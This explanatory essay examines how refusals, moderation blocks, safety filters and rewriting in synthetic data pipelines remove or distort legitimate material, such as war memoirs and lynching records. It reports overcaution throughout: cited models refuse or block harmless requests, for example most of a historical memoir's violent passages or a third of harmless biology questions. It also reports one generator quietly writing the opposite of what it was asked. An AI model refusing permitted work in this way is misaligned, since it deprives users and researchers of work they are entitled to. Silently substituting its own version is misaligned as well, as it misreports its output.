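# How safety filters in synthetic data pipelines distort the record later models learn from

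## How a synthetic data pipeline works and where safety filters act

Language models learn from text, and until a few years ago people had written nearly all of it. Developers now use models to write, rewrite, translate and label much of the text that later models train on, and some of the questions used to test them. A synthetic data pipeline is the sequence of steps that does this. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open release of six models, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

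Safety measures act at several points in such a pipeline, removing some text and changing some of the rest. When this affects one subject more than others, the dataset develops what archivists call an archival silence, a gap in a record caused by missing or distorted documents.

### One memoir's path

A soldier's memoir of a civil war might describe long marches, bad food and a massacre in a village, and name the neighbours who took part.

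The pipeline's operator first decides whether to use the memoir as a seed, which is a document, topic or question that the generator (the model that produces the text) starts from. A small pool of seeds can be enough to generate a whole corpus. *It's All Training* (2026) built a workable pretraining set from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. If no seed touches on the massacre, later steps are unlikely to reintroduce it.

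Next the pipeline cuts the memoir into passages and sends each one to the generator with an instruction, such as to rewrite it as a textbook section. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) breaks this kind of set-up into a rephrasing prompt, an instruction-tuned generator, a source dataset and a second dataset to mix in. The developer of an instruction-tuned generator has trained it to act as an assistant, which usually also teaches it to refuse some requests.

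The pipeline then checks the generated text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a typical arrangement in which a verifier scores each candidate text against references, and the pipeline accepts it, drops it or sends it back for repair a limited number of times. A guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written list of harms, can also check the text at this stage. The pipeline then removes duplicates, broken formatting and personal details. The remaining passages join ordinary web text and code in the training mixture, or become test questions.

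### Refusal training and moderation software

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests through examples and rewards. For Beam, Reflection gave a model the company's safety policy and a request, and had it write several candidate answers. A judge model removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model reworded the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy, and Reflection trained on the result with the policy removed from the prompt. Reflection then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many requests and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A response passed if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused a harmful one or pivoted to something safer. The mixture had five harmful tasks for each harmless one.

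The finished model refuses or pivots on 88.9% of the harmful requests in Reflection's own test and complies with 81.5% of the harmless ones, so it fails to comply with nearly one harmless request in five. The two aims conflicted during training. In the reinforcement learning stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, and a later stage reversed much of this.

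Model size also made a difference. When Reflection increased the model in its safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed, needless refusals fell by 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests also dropped by 3.1%. Pipelines often use much smaller generators because they cost less to run. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used one with 8 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the pattern holds at that size, but operators have reason to test for it.

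Refusal training changes the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the operator has no list of forbidden subjects to read. Given the massacre passage, the generator may rewrite it in full, decline with an apology, or summarise the marches and leave out the killings.

A moderation layer is separate software around the model. In Microsoft's *content filtering*, classifiers check both the request and the reply. If either crosses a set threshold, the service blocks it and returns an error or a filter code. A blocked request therefore yields no text, unlike a refusal, which is a piece of text. The operator can often change the layer's settings but not the generator's training.

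Many operators never change a service's default settings, and because these differ between services, two such operators can lose different passages of the same book. Under Microsoft's *default safety policies*, the service blocks text that it rates medium or high for violence. The medium level includes "historical references to genocide and the Holocaust without endorsement or glorification", and the high level includes content that references forced labour. But the "safe" level covers violence-related terms in history and education, so the service could either block or allow the memoir's account of the massacre. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters of its Gemini service are off unless the operator turns them on, while protections against harms such as child endangerment always apply. Google's filters also rate the probability that content is unsafe, while Microsoft's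 rate its severity.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a word list. It removes a document that contains certain strings, or too many of them, so it treats a threat and a survivor's testimony alike if they share vocabulary. A small classifier instead learns from labelled examples and returns a score. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in their survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, that developers usually rely on rules and on classifiers of short word sequences to filter toxic text, after filtering for quality and removing duplicates.

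Maini and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. They scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5 with both this classifier and a language model, and kept the higher score. Using the higher score catches more unsafe text, but it also means that one mistaken high score is enough to mark a harmless page as unsafe.

Guard models take in more context. Some learn a fixed list of harms in training, and others apply whatever policy the operator puts in the prompt. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection's own guard model, which learned its policy in training. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 categories of harm and flags an item if any score reaches 0.5.

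The filter acts at a score of 0.5, called its threshold. A false positive is harmless text that the filter flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. Suppose a batch holds 1,000 passages about war, of which 50 break the rule (for example, by explaining how to build a bomb) and 950 do not.

| Threshold | Harmful passages caught | False negatives | False positives | Harmless share of what the filter removes |
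|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 of 50 | 5 | 95 of 950 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 35 of 50 | 15 | 19 of 950 | 35% |

With these invented numbers, the lower threshold wrongly flags only 10% of the harmless passages, but two thirds of what it removes is harmless because harmful text is rare. A false positive rate that looks modest on a balanced test can remove much of the material on a subject where nearly every document is legitimate.

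Guard models vary in how they trade off missing harmful content against flagging safe content. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. At that setting, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model that nearly matched Iris at default settings, caught only 46.6%, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had far more false positives than false negatives.

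Such figures also apply poorly to other kinds of text. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own data, and they intend Iris for English conversations between users and assistants, which excludes a memoir chapter. Over-flagging means marking text as harmful when a stated standard would keep it, so the term applies only where someone has written such a standard down.

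### Four ways to lose a passage

The massacre can be missing from the dataset because the generator refuses the request, moderation software blocks it, a filter deletes the text, or a rewrite alters it.

A full refusal is useless as a textbook passage, so a competent cleaning step discards it. The dataset then has one fewer row and no sign that anything was removed. Partial refusals are harder to spot, because a summary that omits the killings described in its source reads like any other summary.

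Blocked requests leave even less of a record. Google returns an error code and, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, clears the content field of a blocked reply. The code indicates a cause to the program that made the call, but a script that skips failed requests loses this information unless somebody wrote it to store errors.

A filter deletes text that already exists, either the memoir before generation or the generator's output afterwards. In principle, the operator can compare the text that entered the filter with the text that passed. But the finished dataset contains only the text that passed, and anyone who downloads it has no list of what was removed.

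Rewriting is unusual because it keeps the row, so the number of rows does not change. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as over 100 billion tokens of safe, explanatory text, aiming to preserve what the pages contained. One of their printed examples starts from the caption of a postcard of the lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, where a mob killed three Black men in 1920. The caption gives the place and year, identifies the victims as Black, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent talks about racism and kindness. The part of the conversation printed in the paper does not mention Duluth, 1920 or the souvenir trade. Those details may appear later, but a reader of the opening alone could not tell which event it concerns, and counting documents about lynching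 would not reveal the loss.

Some pipelines also turn the worst text into examples of refusal. Maini and colleagues did this with pages that scored 4 or 5, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) mixed similar pairs of requests and refusals into the pretraining text. The subject then remains in the data as something an assistant declines to help with.

Rewriting can nonetheless save much of what deletion would lose. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, tested this on 10,000 invented company descriptions in which the current chief executive was public knowledge and the incoming one was private. A model trained on the raw text answered 32% of the public questions and 26% of the private ones. A model trained on text redacted by a commercial detector answered none of either, because the detector had removed every person's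 name. A model trained on text in which a language model had rewritten only the private parts answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones.

### What the filters are for, and what else removes text

Safety filters serve good purposes, and switching them all off would do harm. One purpose is to keep models from learning hazardous knowledge, such as how to build weapons. For models whose weights anyone can download, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. It also acknowledges that a model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later, and that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

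Another reason to filter is to prevent abuse, from harassment to sexual material involving children. Maini and colleagues combined filtering, rewriting and refusal data, and cut the share of attacks that drew harmful output from their model from 38.8% to about 8%, with no loss on standard tests of ability. The third reason is privacy, since models can memorise and repeat personal details, and the neighbours in the memoir may have living families. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean model, describes finding sentences with personal data and replacing the details with generic substitutes.

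Pipelines also remove text for reasons unrelated to safety. Quality filters remove spam, boilerplate and bad writing. Reflection's quality filters cut one large pool of web text for Beam, already free of near-duplicates, from 52.7 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. But a quality classifier may mark a document down for its subject, and it can then act like a safety filter. Reflection evidently saw this risk, because its hand-picked test set for quality classifiers includes well-written documents on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, did barely better than chance on that set, but the set also tests for other weaknesses, so the score doesn't show how the classifier treats taboo subjects in particular.

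Rare content also becomes scarcer when models train on model output, with or without a filter. Jiang and colleagues note that a generator's samples lean towards the patterns most common in its own training data. Over repeated rounds, this can lead to model collapse, which *DataOrchestra* (2026) lists among the risks of synthetic data. A war memoir from an obscure front might be lost this way even if it described no violence, so its absence alone is weak evidence that a safety filter removed it. The evidence would be stronger if equally rare and equally well-written memoirs of peacetime had survived.

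### What developers disclose

The Beam report is a good recent example because it is long and mostly detailed. For quality filtering, Reflection reports the token count of each web domain after every stage and the percentage each stage removed. It also reports the precision and recall of its detector for repetitive pages. When a PDF is corrupt, encrypted or too long, the pipeline records it in a table with the reason.

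Reflection devotes one paragraph to safety filtering of its pretraining data. It writes that it used automated filters to "detect, remove, or redact" content, including personal data and material not safe for work, and that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. The paragraph gives no amounts, thresholds, error rates or breakdown by subject. Reflection reports that its heuristic rules discarded 45.1% of the mathematics text, but an outsider cannot learn whether the safety filters removed any war testimony. Reflection may well have those figures internally. Its table of failed PDFs shows that its engineers know how to build a removal log, which records each lost item, the step that removed it and the reason.

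Other developers have tried to be more open. Maini and colleagues propose that each dataset come with a "data safety report card", which gives safety scores and the frequency of harmful text by category. The card describes the text in the dataset, so it would not show harmless documents that a filter had already removed. The K2 Team released its training data and the code for the pipelines that built it, so an outsider with enough computing power could in principle rerun a step and see which documents it removes.

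## What archivists know about gaps in a record

Every collection leaves things out, even a training set of trillions of tokens. If every omission counted as distortion, the concept would not help an operator decide what to repair. Archivists faced the problem of telling which omissions distort a record long before AI developers did.

The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines a gap as an archival silence whether the absence or distortion that caused it was "unintentional or purposeful". A default setting that nobody checked can therefore cause an archival silence, and the rewritten postcard caption from Duluth may qualify as a distortion.

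This definition covers almost any gap, including harmless ones. David Thomas, who spent most of his career at the UK National Archives, narrows it in *The Silence of the Archive* (Thomas, Fowler and Johnson, 2017). He accepts that silences are unavoidable, but asks that they be "appropriate and properly managed", that they not result from political pressure, poor processes or misused technology, and that people recognise them for what they are.

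This suggests treating a gap in a dataset as a distortion when the dataset has lost more of a subject than its stated purpose justifies. A recipe collection doesn't need war memoirs, but a general history corpus is distorted if it keeps a soldier's account of marches and loses the account of a massacre. If the documentation doesn't mention the loss, users won't know to correct for it.

### Imposed and chosen silence

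Gaps in archives are rarely random. As the archivist Rodney Carter argued in *Of Things Said and Unsaid* (2006), powerful groups create the records that reach an archive and influence what it accepts, and they can silence dissenters by force. Archives may also fail to recognise what a group produces as a record, as with the oral traditions of Native North American peoples. Archivists who are short of money or time pass over some material without meaning to exclude anyone. The groups left out then struggle to write their own history or seek redress.

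The loss of the massacre passage most resembles this unplanned neglect. An operator who leaves a violence filter at its default setting removes the survivors' story without any hostility toward them.

But Carter holds that archivists must leave some gaps unfilled, because some people deliberately keep their records out of archives to retain control over them. Archivists should still fight silences that the powerful impose on others or use to hide their own wrongdoing. A chosen silence can look like an imposed one from outside, so Carter expects archivists to investigate and discuss each case. If a survivor of the massacre had asked the operator to keep their testimony out of training data, its absence would reflect a choice that others should respect.

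Someone also has to notice the gap. Carter asks who could point out a group's absence if neither the archive nor living memory held any trace of it, and finds no easy answer. Traces sometimes survive in the records of those who silenced the group, such as prison and camp files. Pipeline operators who kept their seeds are better placed to notice gaps than historians, who seldom have a list of everything people once wrote.

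### Four moments at which silence enters

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), which deals with the Haitian Revolution, the Haitian American anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter the record when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build narratives, and when they judge in retrospect what was significant. Each of these moments has a rough counterpart in a synthetic data pipeline.

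| Moment | Counterpart in a pipeline | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Making sources | People write the books and web pages that become seeds | The generator also produces text, so a pipeline makes sources twice |
| Making archives | The operator picks seeds, and filters remove documents | Filters can act both before and after generation |
| Making narratives | The generator rewrites a passage as a textbook section | The rewritten text becomes source material for later models |
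| Judging significance | Developers decide how much of each kind of text to train on and what to test | They decide before anyone uses the model, and may not think of it as a historical judgement |

Trouillot separated these moments partly because silences that arise at different points need different remedies. *The Silence of the Archive* mentions that Tony Blair's government decided not to document meetings. Changing a filter can't recover minutes that nobody took, but if a generator refused a passage that exists, the operator can try another generator.

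The match between Trouillot's moments and a pipeline is weakest at the making of narratives. Sherman, Morisson and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Absence*, apply the moments to datasets and note that Trouillot expected scholars to return to them repeatedly. A historian who does so leaves the letters in the archive unchanged. But if a pipeline's next dataset contains only the rewritten text, the narrative has replaced the source.

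### Who should choose what to keep

Archivists use the term "appraisal" for choosing what to keep, and they have long disagreed about who should do it. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats the filtering of toxic text as appraisal too. Someone who drops every page containing a word on a blocklist is deciding, at least in part, who and what matters.

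Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist who wrote an influential manual after the First World War, thought archivists should not choose which records to keep. *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) sets out his reasoning. Records are good evidence because people made and kept them for their own business, with no thought of historians. An archivist who picks out the important ones adds a personal bias and has to guess what future researchers will want, which nobody can do reliably. Jenkinson therefore left the choice to the administrators who had created the records.

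Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives thought the volume of modern records made this unworkable. According to Tschan, the US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as it had before 1930. Schellenberg argued that archivists had to select what to keep, because no government could afford to keep everything and no scholar could find a way through it, but Jenkinson called these ideas "dangerous".

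Schellenberg's *Evidential Values* (1956) gives an example suggesting that a collection can lose nearly all its records without distortion. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices in the United States during the Second World War, cut its programme records to less than 1% of the total. Its staff kept selected records from every major programme at every level, from national to local, so that each part of the work stayed visible. A collection that loses 99% of its records evenly can be less distorted than one that loses 20%, all from a single subject.

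Schellenberg also insisted that archivists judge records with an agency's whole documentation in view. A typical filter scores each document alone, so a document gets the same score whether it is the hundredth account of a massacre or the only one. Schellenberg concluded in the same bulletin, *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), that the considerations in appraisal "cannot be reduced to exact standards", but a filter with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, applies an exact standard.

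Another dispute at the price agency is relevant to pipelines that rephrase text. W. J. Wilson, one of the agency's historians, proposed letting staff destroy administrative files once someone had put the important information into a narrative. Schellenberg objected that an official history reflects its writer's bias, skill and closeness to events, and that archivists must keep the evidence others need to reinterpret that history. By the same reasoning, an operator should keep the original memoir after generating the textbook version.

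Jenkinson's doubt about prediction still applies, since an operator can't know what people will ask later models. His remedy, leaving selection to people who aren't thinking about historians, works less well here. A developer who trains a generator to refuse violent requests is thinking about chat users and so has the disinterest Jenkinson prized, but the refusals can still exclude a much larger share of war testimony than of cookery writing.

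Archives preserve only a small share of documents, no matter who chooses them. The South African archivist Verne Harris described archives as preserving "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of all documents. Carter explains that creators destroy many records, archivists select from the rest, and what they keep decays.

Differences in loss between subjects multiply in the same way. Suppose that seed selection, generation and filtering each keep 80% of passages about war and 95% of everything else. After all three steps, 51% of the war passages remain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), against 86% of the rest. The relative retention of war, which is its retention rate divided by the rate for everything else, is about 0.6. Although no single step looks severe, war has lost about 40% of its weight relative to other subjects.

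### The colonial files

As British colonies approached independence, officials burned some of their files and shipped others to Britain. According to Simon Fowler in *The Silence of the Archive*, the removals were meant to keep colonial officials from being embarrassed or indicted. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans over torture in colonial detention, the British government acknowledged that it still held thousands of the shipped files, now known as the "Migrated Archives".

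In this case, the administration that created the records chose which ones to leave behind, which is uncomfortably close to what Jenkinson recommended. He had worried that administrators might destroy too much, and had no good answer. The case shows how badly his rule can fail when the records incriminate the people choosing what to keep.

It also shows that the word "silence" can cover both hidden and destroyed records. A lawsuit could bring the shipped files to light because they still existed, but nobody can recover the burned ones. In *Archival Silences*, Moss and Thomas question whether such a benign word suits concealment and destruction at all.

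The files left behind in a former British colony could look like an ordinary set of government records, even though the papers that would have corrected the picture were in Britain or had been burned. A filtered dataset can look just as complete to someone who downloads it. The comparison doesn't extend to motives, because an operator whose filter deletes a war memoir is seldom hiding a crime.

### Studying absence, and how data work forgets

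Sherman and colleagues argue for studying a gap before filling it, because correcting a system's visible outputs can draw attention away from the conditions that produced the data. Colonial governments, for example, could write about their subjects, who mostly lacked the means to create their own records. Adding more data from these governments' archives would repeat that imbalance.

A gap can also carry information. Sherman and colleagues discuss the empty entries in ledgers of enslaved people, which show that someone existed whose details nobody recorded. Scholars have compared these entries to a null value, the placeholder a database uses for a missing value. A pipeline could similarly keep an empty row for each passage that failed the filter, in a file alongside the training data.

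Sherman and colleagues also call absence "productive", meaning that it can prompt careful imagination. One of their examples is a cotton sack that an enslaved woman named Rose gave to her nine-year-old daughter Ashley, whom an enslaver had sold away. Rose's great-granddaughter embroidered the story on the sack in 1921. The historian Tiya Miles later wrote a book that draws on other sources to imagine these women's lives, and in it she acknowledges how much remains unknown.

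An operator should not take this as permission to have a generator invent the missing testimony. Miles's readers can see that some of the account is speculation, but invented testimony in a training set looks like any other testimony unless somebody labels it. Carter similarly warns that records archivists create on a group's behalf may misrepresent the group.

Sherman and colleagues caution that data workers can't simply adopt archival theory, and they offer no design guidelines. Muller and Strohmayer (2022), in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences*, focus more on daily data work. They list 14 types of forgetting in three groups: "modest silences", which usually involve no bad intent; "silence as force", which people impose to others' disadvantage; and "ambivalent silences", which may protect or harm.

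Several of these types fit a pipeline closely. A "syntactic silence" arises when software cannot read a few items and someone ignores them as too few to matter, although the failures may share a cause and concern one group of people. A script that skips blocked requests can create the same kind of gap. "Prescriptive forgetting" rests on an alleged consensus that some things are best forgotten, and it is fair to ask whose consensus a written list of harms reflects. A "sanitized erasure" alters data in a way others cannot easily detect, as a smooth rewrite may.

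"Redacted data" protects people but sometimes also harms them. After the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, a former translator burned the papers that proved he had worked for the United States, knowing he might need them for a visa.

The taxonomy is hard to apply from a dataset alone, because its categories depend partly on intention and the dataset doesn't show why someone deleted a row. Muller and Strohmayer's account of how forgetting accumulates is more useful to an operator. Workers at each step tend to take the previous step's output as given. One worker fills in missing values with estimates, and the next can't tell which values are estimates. When labellers disagree about an item, the dataset keeps a single label. A programmer can usually open a function's source code to see the details it hides, but data workers often can't recover the details that earlier steps hid.

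Muller and Strohmayer propose attaching a change history to the data, with reasons where appropriate. They also suggest software that keeps a running count of the records a worker includes and excludes, broken down by attributes such as race or gender, and warns when exclusions pass a set limit. Their paper is conceptual and does not test these tools or measure how common such forgetting is. The count would also cover only attributes that somebody had named beforehand, so it would not solve Carter's problem of the group that nobody remembers.

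### Where the comparison breaks down

One surviving letter in an archive can settle a question, and readers can consult it directly. Training text shifts a model's probabilities, so removing one memoir from trillions of tokens may change little. An archivist's care for unique documents is therefore a poor guide for an operator, for whom it usually matters more whether a whole subject has lost much of its coverage.

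Documenting a gap also helps less with a training set than with an archive. A catalogue note about missing files warns the historian who reads it. A note in a dataset's documentation warns the people who choose the data, but a model trained on that data still learns from what is left.

Archivists vary in their judgement, while a filter repeats the same error across millions of documents. Desai and colleagues note that developers commonly copy past approaches, so others may then adopt the filter. But its consistency also lets an auditor rerun it on new examples to find out what it removes. The contrast is fading as archives automate. *AI in Archival Science*, a 2024 review, describes a project that used machine learning to detect hate speech about COVID-19 when appraising records for a social media archive.

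Deleting a text from a training set does not destroy the original. The memoir stays on library shelves, so the loss is milder than when a file is burned, and often reversible. This is less true of web pages, which change and disappear. Desai and colleagues point out that a training dataset could become the only preserved copy of a deleted page. Surviving originals help only if somebody consults them, and a person who asks a chatbot about the war may never do so.

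Archives also close files for good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of living people, and a filter that removes home addresses serves the same purpose. But an archive can list a closed file in its catalogue, so readers know it exists. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) called the layers of review and record-keeping found in archives "unheard of in ML data collection".

Archivists also have alternatives to removal. According to Desai and colleagues, they consult affected communities about offensive language in colonial records, then mark or annotate it. The Pile, a large English training dataset, took a somewhat similar approach by mostly documenting toxic language instead of filtering it out.

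### Questions for judging a gap

An operator or an outside reviewer can ask five questions about any gap: who made the decision, what rule they followed, whether anyone recorded the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears the loss. The table applies these questions to the colonial files and to two possible losses from the soldier's memoir.

| Question | Colonial files | Massacre passage blocked under a default setting | Neighbours' names replaced for privacy |
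|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Officials of the administration whose conduct the files recorded | The service provider, and an operator who left the setting alone | The operator |
| By what rule? | Keep back what could embarrass or incriminate officials | Block text rated medium or high for violence | Replace the names of private people |
| Did anyone record it? | Not where the public could see it | Only if the script stores error codes | Yes, if the pipeline logs each replacement |
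| Can anyone reverse it? | The shipped files, yes; the burned ones, no | Yes, while the operator still has the memoir | Yes, for someone with access to the original |
| Who bears the loss? | People in former colonies, including those seeking redress | Survivors, and anyone who later asks a model about the war | Mainly researchers, who can consult the book |

Whether a gap is a distortion depends largely on which rule caused it and who bears the loss, while the difficulty of repairing it depends on whether the removal was recorded and can be reversed. In a history corpus, the blocked passage is a distortion because a general rule about violence removed material the corpus is meant to cover. The gap is easy to fix if the operator notices it, but that depends on keeping records from the start. The Huygens Institute's *Silences*, a guide for people who build historical datasets, recommends documenting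 gaps during setup, collection and processing, and telling users about them.

Replacing the neighbours' names is easier to defend, since a corpus can teach the history of the war without identifying private people. But if the same step also replaces the name of the commander who ordered the killings, the privacy rule protects the perpetrator, and the survivors lose the record of who was responsible.

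## Counting refusals and blocked requests

Operators commonly use a classifier to delete refusals from generated text, partly because a model trained on many refusals may learn to refuse too. They usually delete the seed as well, because a training example needs a usable output. Someone who searches the finished dataset for refusals will find none and may conclude that nothing went wrong.

Some of this cleaning is deliberate. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) points out that the makers of some public datasets remove refusals so that models trained on the data refuse less. This may work, but it leaves no examples on the subjects of the refused requests.

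### How pipelines detect refusals

The simplest detector is a list of phrases. *PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a pipeline that generates hate speech for detection research, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I cannot", "as an AI" or "I apologize". This is reasonable for chat replies but risky for rewritten memoirs. If a survivor writes "I cannot describe what I saw", the detector would match "I cannot" and the cleaning step would delete the testimony as a refusal.

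Phrase lists also go out of date. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat Wikipedia pages. The models refuse in different words, so the researchers had to read the first batch of replies from each model by hand and compile a separate list of refusal phrases for it.

A trained classifier handles new wording better. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, built one for a dataset of 16,000 toxic sentences and their polite rewrites in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They took requests from a public collection of real chats, had two models write ordinary answers and refusals, and trained a small multilingual model to tell answers from refusals. Their prompt asked for polite refusals that gave a reason, so anyone who reuses the classifier should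 also test it on curt or partial ones.

As a second safeguard, they ranked the rewrites by multiplying a score for being non-toxic by a score for closeness in meaning to the source. A refusal is non-toxic but has little to do with the source sentence, so it ranks low whatever its wording.

Moskovskiy and colleagues don't report how many rewrites they lost to refusals, but their other counts suggest that few sentences disappeared at this stage. They used nine generators, and the accepted rewrites from all nine add up to exactly the number of source sentences in French (4,310) and Spanish (5,826). At least one model seems to have produced a usable rewrite of nearly every sentence. A pipeline with a single generator has no other model to fall back on when that generator refuses.

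### What refusals did to a COVID-19 dataset

In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a classifier to tell whether a tweet supports or opposes a false claim about COVID-19. Labelled tweets are scarce early in an outbreak, so they had four models write more. They then scored every reply with an off-the-shelf refusal classifier and discarded any that scored above 0.9.

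The table shows how often each model refused and how well the tweet classifier performed after training on 5,000 real examples plus that model's output. The score is macro F1, which weights the three labels (supports, opposes, neither) equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Source of added data | Refusal rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 0.765 |
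| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.7% | 0.692 |
| Translation into another language and back | – | 0.789 |
| None | – | 0.773 |

The more a model refused, the worse its data performed, and adding data from the two models that refused most gave a lower score than adding none. Four models are too few to establish a cause, especially as they also differ in age and size. Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because good tweets should not lower the score even when there are fewer of them, so some of the remaining tweets must have been poor.

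One likely fault is what Choi and colleagues call task flipping. They asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that boiled garlic cures COVID-19, and once it wrote a tweet mocking the idea. A refusal classifier doesn't flag such a tweet, so the tweet enters the dataset labelled "supports". Choi and colleagues report only one refusal rate per model, so readers can't tell whether supporting tweets disappeared more often than opposing ones.

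Refusal rates depend at least as much on the request as on the model. *PersonaHate* reports that GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of 3,400 direct requests for hateful text about 34 identity groups, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. Developers intend these refusals, and they benefit most users, but they create a problem for people who build hate speech detectors, because the few examples that get through may cover only the groups and expressions that the safeguards miss.

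### An Ottoman prisoner's memoir

The most detailed case of loss through blocked requests involves a war memoir. Osman Agha of Timișoara, an Ottoman subject, spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria during the wars of the late seventeenth century. He finished his memoir in 1724, and only one copy of the manuscript survives. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate it into English one sentence at a time, using code adapted from one of Google's examples.

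Tekgürler submitted 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences for translation, and 208 came back untranslated. Models sometimes fail for no clear reason, so Tekgürler resubmitted those 208. The second pass produced 34 more translations and left 174 sentences untranslated, or 23% of the original set. If every sentence had been equally likely to fail on each pass, only about 57 would have remained untranslated. Most of the failures therefore depended on the sentences themselves.

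Ottoman Turkish is an extinct language with few digital resources, which might have led the filters to misclassify it. To check, Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation of the memoir. After two passes, 328 of 1,699 German sentences, or 19%, remained untranslated. One produced an empty reply with no safety flag, so Tekgürler set it aside and analysed the other 327. Since the filters also blocked much of the German, the memoir's content seems to be the main cause of the blocking.

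Gemini's filters rated each sentence in four categories and could block it for several at once. Adding up Tekgürler's counts gives the following totals.

| Category | Ottoman Turkish (174 blocked) | German (327 blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

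Tekgürler calls the two patterns broadly similar, although sexual content accounts for noticeably more of the German blocks. The language or the translators' wording evidently made some difference.

The translation lost the most text at the turning points of the story. Sentences blocked for hate speech, dangerous content and harassment together were most common near the beginning, where Osman Agha is captured, and near the end, where he flees across Austria in disguise. Sentences blocked for sexual content were concentrated around his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman. Those blocked for harassment, alone or with hate speech, occurred throughout.

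One blocked sentence describes how a captor beat Osman Agha and sent him to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles. The filters flagged it in all four categories, including sexual content, probably because the Ottoman word for a workshop, *kerhâne*, means a brothel in modern Turkish. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the model could translate a sentence that the filters around it had blocked. In another blocked sentence, the speaker accuses a man of raping a young woman, and the filters rated it as highly sexually explicit. A third describes how Austrian officers shot some of their own men for robbing and murdering Muslims.

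One sexual scene involving a fifteen-year-old stayed blocked even with the adjustable filters off, as it should under a fixed protection for children. But Gemini also failed to translate a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl reports a sexual assault. A court or aid agency relying on the service could lose crucial testimony.

According to the study's abstract, Gemini flagged between 14% and 23% of the manuscript. The 23% is the Ottoman result, 174 of 755 sentences. The German result is 19%. None of the counts in the body yields 14%, which may come from an earlier run or a different denominator. Anyone who cites the study should give the 23% and 19% with the counts behind them. Both percentages are shares of sentences rather than of text, and the German version divides the same book into more than twice as many sentences as the Ottoman version.

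The study covers one book and one older model. Google now leaves the adjustable filters off by default, so the same experiment might lose much less of the text today. The study is still good evidence that a filter can remove a large, non-random share of a legitimate historical source.

### Rates on newer models

In a more recent test, refusal rates still ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models given identical questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The questions came in sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin.

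An overall refusal rate can also mislead. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark, lists Grok 4.20 on its online leaderboard as refusing 46% of all questions but only 3% of the harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as refusing 32% of the harmless ones. An operator building an ordinary biology corpus would lose far more to refusals with Claude Sonnet 4.6, since nearly all the seeds would be harmless.

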